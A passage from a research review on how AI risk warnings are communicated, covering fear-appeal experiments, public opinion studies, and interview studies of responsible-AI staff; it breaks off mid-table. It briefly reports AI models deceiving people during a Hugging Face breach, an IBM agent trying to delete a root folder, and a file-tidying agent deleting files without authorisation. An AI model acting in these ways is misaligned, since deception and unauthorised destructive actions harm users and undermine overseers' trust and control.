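Participants in these experiments lost nothing whichever answer they gave, whereas an executive who postpones a launch may lose a bonus, a customer or the board's confidence, and a tester who reports a fault may lose a friend. The surveys by Mayer and colleagues and the NASA records involve real jobs, but nobody assigned the messages at random, so these sources lack much of the control that made the experiments useful.

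The scenarios also leave out competitors. When Park's students reported the bug, nobody else was about to sell a radiation machine with the same defect. An AI executive may believe that a rival will release an equally dangerous model within weeks, so that by delaying, the company would lose its lead and protect hardly anyone. To answer that argument, a tester would need evidence about how much the delay would reduce the harm and what the rival is likely to do, whatever partner or wording the tester chose.

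The scenario in Park's first experiment also left little doubt about the danger, because the bug would almost certainly kill the patients it affected. With AI, executives and testers often disagree about whether the danger exists. A model may misbehave in a test because the task was artificial, or behave well because it recognised the test. Researchers have apparently not run experiments in which executives or board members receive such ambiguous evidence and decide whether to release a model. Surveys of directors would be a poor substitute, because a director can rank AI among the company's top risks and still vote to keep the launch date.

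Companies could run part of the missing experiment themselves. Before a real launch, executives could practise the launch decision using findings from an older model whose later record the organisers know. The organisers would randomly assign half the executives to receive a finding from the product team's own testers and half to receive the same finding from an outside evaluator. One company has too few executives for a firm result, but several could run the experiment together. Even with 100 executives split equally, the experiment would reliably detect only differences of about 0.56 standard deviations or more, so the organisers would do best to start by testing changes likely to have a large effect.

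## Experiments on messages to the public

People outside an AI company who believe a warning about a release still have little control over it, and they may doubt that anything they do will help. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how people react to frightening messages, mostly warnings about smoking, disease and road safety. Experiments with messages about AI are newer, and most took place before OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July 2026.

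### Threat and a way to respond

A fear appeal is a message that tries to move people to act by describing a threat to them. The communication scholar Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992) to explain why such messages work in some studies and fail in others.

In the model, as Witte (1995) explains it in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, a reader first judges the threat, meaning how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems small or irrelevant, the reader ignores the message. If it seems large, the reader then judges efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. Readers who think they can protect themselves act against the danger, while those who think they can't try to get rid of the fear by avoiding the subject, denying the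 danger or deciding that somebody is manipulating them. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, the psychologists Janis and Feshbach had described similar reactions in 1953.

Readers switch from one response to the other at what Witte calls the critical point, where the threat begins to outweigh their confidence in the remedy. If that confidence is moderate, a more frightening message should work better up to this point and worse beyond it.

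Witte gives examples of both ways a message can fail. In 1988, American officials advised about 80 million households to test their homes for radon, a gas that can cause lung cancer. The test was cheap and the problem was easy to fix, but few people responded because they assumed their homes had less radon than average. After the Chernobyl accident, European authorities reassured people that their own countries' reactors were safe. But in a poll near two French nuclear power stations, only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect them if one happened.

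The public warning about the file-tidying agent does well by this standard because it describes a loss users can picture and tells them to keep a backup. A warning that AI could kill everyone describes a far more severe harm but offers readers no similar way to protect themselves. Its usual recommendation is to support regulation, and readers may doubt both that the rules would work and that their own support would help bring them about.

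### How well fear appeals work

Fear appeals usually persuade people a little. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 participants, most of whom had read or watched messages about health. It averaged each study's results for attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and found an overall effect of 0.29 standard deviations. A typical person who saw the more frightening message was therefore more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group.

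Messages that told people they could respond effectively had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages that did not. The average effect was also 0.43 for messages recommending something people do once, such as getting a vaccination, and 0.21 for messages recommending something they have to keep doing, such as exercising. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired. Highly frightening messages did no better or worse than moderately frightening ones, but only 21 samples allowed that comparison, too few to rule out a fair-sized difference in either direction.

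The 0.21 effect of messages without a remedy can be reconciled with Witte's model, because Witte expects readers to fall back on what they already know. Smokers, for example, already know that quitting is possible. Few people have such knowledge about preventing an AI catastrophe, so leaving out the remedy could matter more in messages about AI. One study in the set suggests how much it could matter. A threat had no effect on the intentions of 277 people whose message offered little reassurance that they could respond (−0.01), but a large effect on 278 people whose message offered more (0.81).

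*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-old dispute over whether fear appeals work. Critics argue that such messages make people defensive and succeed only in rare cases. Evidence is thinnest on whether fear appeals change behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, found that they affected attitudes more than intentions to get vaccinated. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and in that study a flipchart with a fear appeal did not lead more people to get a tetanus vaccine than a flipchart without one.

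### Articles and talks about AI risk

In an American survey experiment, a single sentence about AI risk had little effect on support for developing AI. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) found that 55% of people who read that AI might end humanity supported developing it, compared with 58% of those who read no such statement.

Whole articles have a larger effect. An Oxford master's student, who posted the results under the name Johanna, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by escaping control. One covered only the danger, another described promising work on reducing it, and the third began with fear and ended with hope. The survey dates from 2023 or 2024, before readers had an incident like the Hugging Face breach to think of.

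The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Of those who read it, 9% called the risk of an existential catastrophe extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. The frightening article also had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support for the agency was highest among those who read the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles could be due to chance.

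The readers' other answers fit Witte's model. People who felt more fear were more likely to support regulation, but those who read the hopeful article thought regulation would be more effective and found the article more credible. However, the study used only one article for each tone, and the hopeful one also contained different facts. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

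Reading about ordinary harms can also change opinions about AI. In May 2024, researchers surveyed about 3,000 Americans for an experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025. Some read a 405-word mock news article about what AI could do to jobs, schools and public safety, with no mention of extinction. On seven-point scales, the article made their expectations of AI's effects 0.80 points more negative but raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by only 0.21 points. It also slightly lowered their trust in science.

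On other subjects too, people's beliefs can change more than their policy opinions do. For *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a program that helps people write a story about their own life after some future event. In an experiment with 1,007 Americans, one group used it to imagine waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In another, with 894 people, one group used it to imagine a cyberattack on satellites. The comparison groups either read an expert's story on the same subject or used the program to write about something unrelated.

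| Effect of writing the personal story (standard deviations) | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk feels, compared with expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk feels, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

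The risk came to feel closer by about the same amount in both experiments, while policy attitudes changed much more in the second. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest this is because satellite security is less politically divisive, but they also used different questions to measure attitudes in that experiment. In both experiments, the effects tended to be larger among people who said they knew little about the subject, although in the second this difference was clear only in the comparison with unrelated writing. The same could be true of AI, which few people know in detail.

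*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a similar pattern among 89 people who attended a talk at Harvard. Soares, who runs a research institute that warns about AI, argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, and Kestin put counterarguments to him. The audience's median estimate of the probability of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power rose from 50% to 70%.

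That rise in the median overstates the change, because the median could move only in big steps between the survey's seven ranges of probability. The average rose by 6 points, and 54 of the 89 chose the same range both times. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher answer and none a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, none gave a higher answer and two gave a lower one. There was no comparison group, and people who have just spent an hour with a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. In a small pilot study, Wilson used an even weaker measure, asking readers of one explainer article whether it had made them more concerned. About half said it had.

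### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks. Their argument relies on the distraction hypothesis, the idea that talk of extinction draws attention away from current harms from AI, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar* describes this argument and disputes it.

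In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*PNAS*, 2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms. They ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Participants were Americans and, in one experiment, also Britons. They saw five news headlines with short introductions about extinction, present harms or benefits, while a control group saw none. Participants then rated each kind of outcome.

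Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't make people rate it as less capable of causing present harms, and in the first experiment that rating rose by 0.18. Participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result did suggest that extinction headlines distract people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who saw these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of significance after correction for the large number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4,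 so any real drop was probably small.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments support that conclusion for individual readers' ratings, which don't compete because a person can give every danger nine out of ten. But parliaments have a fixed number of sitting days, and newspapers have only one front page. A survey of readers can't settle critics' claims about where legislators, funders and editors put their effort. Researchers could test those claims by tracking hearings, grants or news coverage before and after prominent extinction warnings.

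### Jobs, children and extinction

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. They wanted to find out which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition. Using maximum difference scaling, they showed each participant 15 sets of four messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set.

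Messages about jobs scored highest, closely followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and extinction came last, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six themes. With only three messages per theme, one bad message can distort a theme's score. For example, a message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality lowered the score for the mental health theme.

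The method ranks messages but doesn't measure whether any of them works. Participants had to pick the most and least compelling of four messages, even if all four would have persuaded them to sign a petition, or none would. The study didn't test whether they would actually sign one. In the focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So the theme that came first may be a poor way to get people to write to their representatives.

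Trippenbach and colleagues explain why extinction came last using terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and cling to their existing beliefs. They concede that they have no direct evidence of this for AI. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions from the theory and found support for none, though there is a hint in its favour in their figures. In studies that measured the result on the same day, messages that mentioned death had an average effect of 0.16, against 0.34 for those that didn't, a gap that would pass an ordinary significance test. But these were different studies on different subjects, and the mention of death may not have caused the gap.

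Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI. The paper argues that campaigners should start with jobs and children, because a scandal over chatbots and teenage suicide could lead to safety tests before release and independent audits, which could also reduce catastrophic risks. It acknowledges that politicians might only impose age limits on chatbots.

### The dial tests of summer 2026

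In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down while they listen to a message, so researchers can see which sentences pleased or annoyed them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in late July and mid-August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious doesn't name a client in this summary, but it calls the case against regulation the "opposition script", so whoever commissioned the work probably favours regulation.

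The most effective narrative had four steps. It began with present problems such as jobs, harm to children and privacy, then described the Hugging Face breach, including the models' deception. It moved on to future catastrophes and ended with specific remedies, including government tests and a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis.

The second step was new in August. The July script instead quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Most participants in August had not heard of the Hugging Face breach, and many were horrified by it. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

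Nobody can estimate the size of that effect from these tests. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and the scripts also differed in other ways. The August version included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising. The August groups also met after more news about the breach had come out. Engagious does not report the number of participants or their scores. The dial records reactions that last seconds, from people who know that a discussion will follow.

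### Why the results seem to conflict

A reader could conclude from these studies that extinction messages work, that they are the least effective messages, or that they work once there is a real incident to point to. Differences in what the studies compared and measured explain part of the disagreement.

| Study | Comparison | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna | Extinction article or no article | Perceived risk, policy support, intentions |
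| Hoes and Gilardi | Extinction headlines or none | Mainly views of what AI could do |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Extinction or five other themes | Which message seems most compelling |
| Engagious | July script or August script | Reactions during the message and discussion |

Suppose 10% of people would sign a petition with no message, 14% after a message about extinction and 18% after one about jobs. An experiment with a control group would show that the extinction message works, which is consistent with it ranking below the jobs message.

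The dial tests and the ranking also agree more than their headlines suggest. Engagious put present harms first and reached catastrophe only in the third step. In July, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes, so a campaigner who only wants agreement with those policies may not need to convince anyone that AI could end humanity. Fear might still affect how hard people press for a policy, as Johanna's result on the pause suggests. Hoes and Gilardi included signing a petition for responsible AI development among their outcomes, but their article concentrates on how people rated the dangers.

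It's also unclear whether the breach changed public opinion or just gave campaigners a better example. The second seems more likely for the August participants, since most of them hadn't heard of the breach. A proper test would show everyone the same opening about present harms, then randomly assign them to see the executives' warnings, the story of the breach or nothing more. With about 400 people per group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in opinion. They would need about 1,000 per group to detect a rise in real petition signatures from 10% to 14%.

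### Who delivers the message and how long it lasts

The July dial test suggests that the messenger matters, since conservatives were unmoved by the people who build AI. Scientists may also lack credibility. According to *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025), Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, chiefly because they think AI research is causing unintended consequences. That might make an AI scientist's warning less welcome, or more believable because it goes against their own field. In an online experiment about AI's effect on the environment, it made little difference whether the source was a scientist or a journalist.

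Telling people that experts agree may make a message more persuasive. *How scientific consensus messaging promotes public support* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which people who read that scientists agreed about socially beneficial AI perceived more agreement and, as a result, became more supportive of research on it. Those messages were optimistic, and an honest message about extinction risk couldn't claim the same consensus because researchers disagree widely about it.

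None of the experiments on AI risk described here included a follow-up with participants weeks later. In the fear-appeal studies, 27 samples had results from more than two weeks after the message, with average effects of 0.35 where the message mentioned death and 0.46 where it didn't, so the effects of health messages can evidently last that long. But many of these studies tested field campaigns on familiar subjects, which people are reminded of in everyday life, whereas someone who reads one article about AI may hear the opposite view the next day.

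### The most moving message and the most accurate one

A message test identifies which messages move people but doesn't check whether those messages leave them with true beliefs. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present harm, such as a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, "regardless of how common they may be". They explain that such stories work partly because people judge how often something happens by how easily an example comes to mind. A campaign that relies on this may tell parents a true story and still leave them with a very wrong idea of the danger.

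Persuasion studies have the same problem when any rise in concern counts as success. The Harvard audience's average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, while the median answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. The Harvard question assumed that AI companies would face little outside interference, which should push answers up, and the researchers may be wrong. But the study can't show whether the audience's beliefs became more accurate.

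Some critics object to frightening people at all. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* lists this objection among the ethical concerns about health campaigns that use fear to change behaviour. The objection is strongest when the fear exceeds the evidence or the audience can't do anything about the danger. If the danger is real, though, a soothing message also misleads. The hopeful article in the Oxford experiment would have been as manipulative as a scare story if its author had privately expected the safeguards to fail.

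When campaigners start with jobs and children in order to get rules against catastrophe, their supporters may not have agreed to those rules. The present harms are real and people were already worried about them, but someone who signs a petition to protect children from chatbots has not agreed to stronger export controls on AI chips, which Engagious tested in the same narrative. Stating both aims in the petition would mostly answer this objection, but might lose some signatures.

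Safety staff can reduce the conflict by settling the claims first and then testing only wordings that convey them correctly. For the file-tidying agent, the version that scores best on a dial might be "This assistant could delete your family photos tonight." That is true, but a customer who gives it ten tasks a day has only about a 3% chance of any unauthorised action on a given day. The testers could try several versions and ask readers a week later whether they have made a backup and how often they think the fault occurs. If the version that produces the most backups leaves readers expecting a deletion every night, the testers should choose one that produces slightly fewer backups but leaves readers with an accurate idea of the rate.

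## What interviews and observation show inside technology companies

Researchers who want to know what happens to warnings inside technology companies have mostly had to ask the people who give them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of AI practitioners, published between 2019 and August 2025. Interviews were the main method, in 106 studies with an average of 27 participants each, and 28 studies used surveys. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people work and ask them about it, and only two included controlled experiments. The time Nahar and colleagues spent in one organisation's project meetings is therefore unusual.

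In these studies, hundreds of people explain why responsible AI (RAI) work is hard, but there is little evidence on which remedies help. Deng and colleagues urge researchers to stop cataloguing the problems and start testing solutions in real companies. They have direct experience of the field, since five of the nine work at Microsoft and all nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed.

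### What has improved since 2019

Practitioners now know much more about responsible AI. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or transparency as part of their job until a researcher asked. In more recent studies, even people without a responsible AI role can usually explain why it matters. Most of this evidence comes from different people at different times, but Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. Those practitioners thought people had come to treat AI ethics as more important.

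Companies have made some improvised work routine. Developers used to discover bias by accident or bring it up in "water cooler conversations", but many practitioners interviewed since 2023 describe set procedures for finding it. Some companies now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

The main complaint from 2019 through 2025 is that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention it. Practitioners describe understaffed teams and deadlines set by others, and many papers report that leaders push back when responsible AI work would cost money or delay a launch.

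That figure counts papers that mention the problem, so it can't show what share of companies have it. Several research teams may have interviewed people at the same few American firms, and only nine papers included participants from Asia.

Some of the trouble lies in communication. Engineers often lack training in explaining test results to managers, while people with a background in law or ethics struggle to turn a policy into something an engineer can build. The people explaining a model can also be wrong about it. In a 2020 study, data scientists put too much trust in charts they didn't fully understand and explained away a model's suspicious behaviour.

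### Fourteen ways to make the case

*RAI Advocacy* (Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how employees argue for responsible AI (RAI). It draws on interviews with 22 RAI advocates, employees who press colleagues to deal with the harms of AI products. Sixteen worked at the same large technology company as two of the researchers. Only eight of the 22 had RAI in their job descriptions, while six trained or advised product teams as volunteers and the rest spoke up when an issue arose in their ordinary work.

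The researchers asked for examples of advocacy and pushback, and for advice for others. They sorted the answers into five challenges and fourteen strategies.

| Challenge | Strategies |
|---|---|
| Colleagues don't know about RAI | Speak up at the right moment; use real or personal examples; build an audience and adapt to it |
| They don't see how it applies to their product | Show the business value; use existing policies and practices; appeal to beliefs they already hold |
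| They see advocates as opponents | Act as a partner; stress shared goals; avoid RAI vocabulary; talk through how the system could go wrong |
| Nobody is sure what the risks are | Collect views from different specialists; put concerns in short, concrete documents |
| Nobody is sure what to do | Accept partial progress; draw on a network of allies |

### What advocates tell executives

One advocate showed executives a table in a format they already used, which rates each activity as "crawl", "walk" or "run". All 50 rows were red and rated "crawl". The executives were taken aback and wanted to get to "walk", and the advocate had a timeline and a staffing request ready.

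The table apparently got their attention, but "crawl" describes how developed a company's procedures are, not how much harm could result. Fifty identical ratings also don't help anyone decide which row to fix first. As with a coloured risk matrix, executives might fund whichever rows have ratings that are easiest to raise.

Other advocates chose someone else to deliver the message. One suggested that when an executive cares most about customer feedback, the person who normally supplies it should present what customers think about responsible AI. Advocates also take a concern up the hierarchy one level at a time, winning agreement at each.

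One advocate recommended giving allies a single page, a few slides or a recording that sets out the problem and the proposed remedy, so that they have something to pass on. This is probably the study's most useful suggestion for safety staff, because people shorten findings anyway as they pass them up a company. A tester who writes the one-page version can make sure it still includes the range of uncertainty and the deadline for a decision.

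The same advocate also described a failure from early in their career. They followed the usual advice to make a business argument, and presented an RAI goal to an executive on the grounds that customers cared about it. They had worked on the business case with their own managers beforehand. The executive took the presentation as a claim that the company's AI was racist, which the advocate had not said, and kept returning to race.

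Advocates found that their own experience could make a point memorable. Growing up in East Africa had also helped one advocate notice cultural gaps that colleagues missed. But Duran and colleagues found that telling personal stories exposed advocates to slights and let opponents use their identities against them.

### What advocates tell product teams

Advocates try to make responsible AI (RAI) look less like extra work to product teams. One team had decided not to run its AI on confidential emails, and an advocate pointed out that this was already an RAI measure because it protected privacy. This approach is friendlier than starting with what the team has neglected, but the team might conclude that it has done enough.

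Some advocates avoid the term "responsible AI" (RAI) and talk about good design for users. Another noticed that RAI vocabulary could make people more eager to argue against the task than to do it. When that happens in a meeting, this advocate drops the terms and asks the team to imagine three things that might go wrong over the next year and how to make them less likely. This keeps more of the discussion on harm than when an employee cites a rule instead of stating a moral objection.

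Advocates also prefer documents written for one team. One advocate who sent people to the company's general guidance got so many questions back that it was quicker to spend an afternoon writing a page for their team. Numbers can also help advocates report progress, since prevented harms are otherwise invisible. But one manager wanted research proposals to state how much carbon the research would remove, which an advocate called impossible.

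Where the company has a formal policy, advocates can point to it. One compared a policy to a hammer that you should first tap gently, hoping someone else will finish the job. Another described a review committee that can stop a product from shipping if it misses a minimum standard. Advocates can be gentle when everyone in the room knows a policy backs them, so it's hard to tell how much of their success comes from their tone.

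### The cost to advocates and the trouble with success stories

Much of the work that responsible AI advocates do is unpaid and comes on top of another job. One advocate said that having requests for resources repeatedly turned down hurts your self-esteem. Another had leaders who said they loved responsible AI but did not include it in the goals the company used to judge its staff.

Advocates also turn to each other for help. When their companies began shipping generative AI, one group worked out the new review process together, and others hoped to pool their contacts to get a budget. But some wondered how long they could continue. One decided to work mostly with colleagues who already cared, because working with the others was too draining. When advocates do this, the teams that most need persuading may hear from them the least.

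All fourteen strategies come from advocates' own accounts. Duran and colleagues did not interview the executives and engineers the advocates tried to persuade, or check whether any product changed. Suppose 1,000 advocates raise a concern, half of them with a one-page summary, and 20% succeed either way. Then 100 people could honestly say that they used a summary and succeeded, even though the summary made no difference.

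The researchers also note that American AI policy favoured RAI at the time of the interviews. The same approach might work less well in a company eager to please a government that does not favour RAI.

### What has made companies pay attention

*Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (Wang, Datta and Dickerson, 2024) examines what had worked in the past to get companies to prioritize responsible AI. It draws on interviews, held between July and September 2023, with 16 practitioners from 13 companies who knew how their company set its responsible AI priorities.

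Every participant mentioned fear of bad press. Several found it useful to have a list of other companies' failures ready, and one called such a list the most effective argument. The data scientists whom Nahar and colleagues observed apparently took little notice of such stories. Both findings could be right, because executives worry about the company's name, while engineers may see that a story involves a different kind of product from their own.

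Bad press can also discourage work on responsible AI. One participant's company was doing such work but kept quiet about it and avoided visible changes, in case journalists criticised the attempt. Praise motivated hardly anyone, though one organisation wanted to live up to an ethics award.

Nearly all participants also cited the law. Companies fear large fines, and one participant said they also fear weak lawsuits, because the legal process could expose embarrassing material. Outside consultants could sometimes get things done that employees could not. Three participants recommended combining a number with a story about what a user experiences, but practitioners often found the story easier to produce than the number. Some advice was more modest, such as being pleasant to work with and answering emails.

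Deng and colleagues list four arguments that practitioners hope will win support: responsible AI can take less effort than people fear, it protects long-term profit and reputation, customers want it, and regulators require it or soon will. They add that many practitioners think profit arguments tend to produce superficial compliance. Some companies have adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations, while doing little about the harm.

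### Incentives, late consultation and authority

Three earlier interview studies show how long some of these problems have lasted. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) is based on interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 AI ethics practitioners and observation of industry workshops and training programmes. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) is based on interviews with 26 people from eight companies between February and July 2023.

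Incentives for responsible AI (RAI) work were poor from the start. In 2019, eleven of the 26 people in the study by Rakova and colleagues did their RAI work as volunteers, and some struggled to explain it in their performance reviews. Companies most often judged interviewees on work that brought in revenue. Several organisations created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to launch. Ali and colleagues found that performance metrics discouraged ethics work and that frequent reorganisations disrupted it. The 2026 review found more dedicated roles and some better targets, but far fewer people still work on RAI than on building the products.

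Companies also tend to ask for advice late. One scientist in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues joined a major launch three months before release and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Another participant had learned to recommend only fixes that a team could apply at the end of development, since that was when most teams first thought about responsible AI. Before some public demonstrations, one company hurriedly introduced a list of blocked terms, which broke other systems. Deng and colleagues still describe starting responsible AI work just before launch, or even afterwards, as a common way for it to fail.

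Authority is the hardest problem to solve with better communication. In 2019, several people thought colleagues listened to their concerns because they themselves were senior. Ali and colleagues conclude in their interview study, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), that ethics workers have to rely on influence and personal charisma because formal structures don't support them. This often puts them at personal risk, particularly if they come from marginalised backgrounds.

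Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had much more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it. One company built a fairness measure into the platform its engineers use to compare versions of a product, but a participant said that getting people to act on the measure was a separate matter. People inside the companies already knew about some of the problems that dominated the news after generative AI products were released, but the companies had not made them a priority.

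Several staff saw themselves as providers of information and thought product managers should decide, since those managers also have to consider cost and benefits to users. But when Rakova and colleagues ran a workshop on their findings, multiple groups independently called for the power to veto an AI system. They wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to the board, to have this power, and thought nobody should be able to overrule a veto. By 2026 some companies had set up review boards, but according to Deng and colleagues these are rare and often lack clear authority.

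### What gets lost when staff can only persuade

Without that authority, ethics staff present a concern as something the company already cares about. Ahlawat and colleagues describe staff presenting it as a legal problem, a product flaw or a public relations crisis. The legal version works best. One participant said that if a single lawyer calls something a legal requirement, no executive's objection can override it.

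A harm that fits none of these versions is unlikely to be addressed. A product manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get a fix done if it would seriously hurt the product's results and there was no legal risk soon. One engineer wanted to promote better local civic content, but the product team resisted because too little content was involved to affect the team's main targets.

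The file-tidying agent's failures would get attention under this system, because customers who lose their files will complain. But a model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's network may work perfectly for its customer, the criminal, so safety staff who describe every danger as a product flaw could have no good way to describe that one.

### What developers of AI agents notice and fix

Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 developers of AI agents from different product teams at IBM for *The Perils of Agency*. They published the study in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face. The developers discussed which risks concerned them, ranked five risks to their own product and explained how they had tried to control one.

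| Risk | Developers who raised it (of 35) |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate results | 19 |
| Actions that nobody can explain or trace | 16 |
| Leaks of company secrets or personal information | 14 |
| Damage to connected tools and data, or misuse of them | 10 |
| The agent breaks its own rules | 8 |
| Unclear responsibility for the agent's actions | 8 |

The company's cybersecurity team has already flagged one agent for "trying to find and delete root folder", the folder that contains everything else on a system.

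Lee and colleagues conclude that developers pay more attention to risks that threaten the product than to wider harms such as job losses and invasions of privacy. Their conclusion about privacy is less convincing, because the 14 developers who worried about leaks were worried partly about personal information.

Developers ranked a risk higher if it would make the agent perform badly (14 people), discourage users (13), cause failures after launch (12), break regulations (11) or conflict with business goals (9). One developer gave low priority to the risk of exploiting users' trust because it came much later in the product plan. Developers also tended to rank a risk higher if they didn't know how to fix it, which is mildly encouraging for a tester who has found a serious danger but has no solution.

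Developers can agree that a risk matters and still not fix it. Twenty-two said that safeguards add engineering work, and 12 said that they conflict with the agent's performance. Fifteen described risks in parts that another team had built or that they considered someone else's job. One said that reproducibility failures were the organisation's responsibility and that regulation was "not really my concern". A warning about the file-tidying agent should therefore name the team that owns the settings file that contains the password, because the engineers who built the agent may not be able to change that file.

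Some developers don't have a good fix. They can make the agent ask for approval, restrict its tools or make its actions reversible, but many of these limits make it less useful. Fourteen had added checks on the agent's work, often using a second AI model. But 17 worried that their safeguards were inconsistent, often because the safeguards also relied on AI. Ten had trouble testing for risks. So engineers who do nothing after a tester's warning may still have believed it.

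All of the developers worked for one company and had already tried to deal with risks in their agents, so other developers may notice less. The numbers also count only those who raised a subject in an interview of about an hour, so someone who didn't mention leaks may still worry about them.

### Does persuasion work, or does it fill a gap?

These studies fit two explanations of what advocates do. Companies may respond to good communication, in which case more staff should learn it. Or staff may have become skilled at persuasion because they have no power to decide, and their skill may make only a small difference.

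The best evidence that communication matters is that it sometimes leads to new rules. Ahlawat and colleagues describe release reviews that were optional at first, so ethics staff had to chase product teams to take part. The reviews eventually became compulsory with support from leaders, which someone had to win. Rules also don't remove the need for explanation, because a team can know what standard a policy sets without knowing how its particular product can meet it.

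Crises provide evidence for the other explanation, that ethics staff lack authority. Around elections, or when the media attack a product, companies give these staff more control than usual and let them make changes quickly. Their influence grows much faster than their communication skills could have improved. However, a crisis also makes the harm easier to see, so authority may not account for the whole difference.

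Lack of authority seems to explain more than poor communication does when the advice would delay a product or remove part of it. In one dispute over a generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to block certain sensitive requests and outputs, but the product team saw the ability to handle them as an exciting feature to sell. The product team accepted more cautious advice about other parts of the system but kept the feature. Communication probably matters more for changes that take a team little effort, such as adding a measurement or running a workshop.

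If testers could veto a launch, product teams could no longer ignore them but might also tell them less. One of Duran's advocates had heard a colleague say that a plan would make "the RAI people" unhappy, and wondered how the two sides could stop hiding from each other. A participant in the study by Wang and colleagues said of their own team, "We try not to be a gate. We try to be a steering wheel."

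A company with good records could compare the two explanations when it makes a review compulsory, by checking how often product teams follow the same testers' advice before and after the change. If teams follow the advice much more often while the reports stay the same, the testers mainly lacked authority. None of these interview studies includes such records.

It is also uncertain how much of this applies to the companies building the most powerful models. Deng and colleagues mostly reviewed studies of older kinds of AI, and they call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Safety staff at these companies may already have the formal role in releases that many RAI advocates were still trying to get. But they also ask for more, since a finding about hacking can delay the company's main product, whereas many of the advocates' successes took only an afternoon of a product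 team's time.

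## What company rules and staff surveys show about reporting concerns

Safety staff at the largest AI companies have some of what the ethics teams in the interview studies wanted. They have a formal role in release decisions, though few have a veto, and they have somewhere to take a concern if their managers ignore it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules describe how a warning can go from the tester to the board and, if that fails, to a government office.

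### Who can stop a release

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, specialists assess a model and executives decide what to do about it, but the specialists' power differs between the two companies. The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and OpenAI's staff reporting policy of January 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
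|---|---|---|
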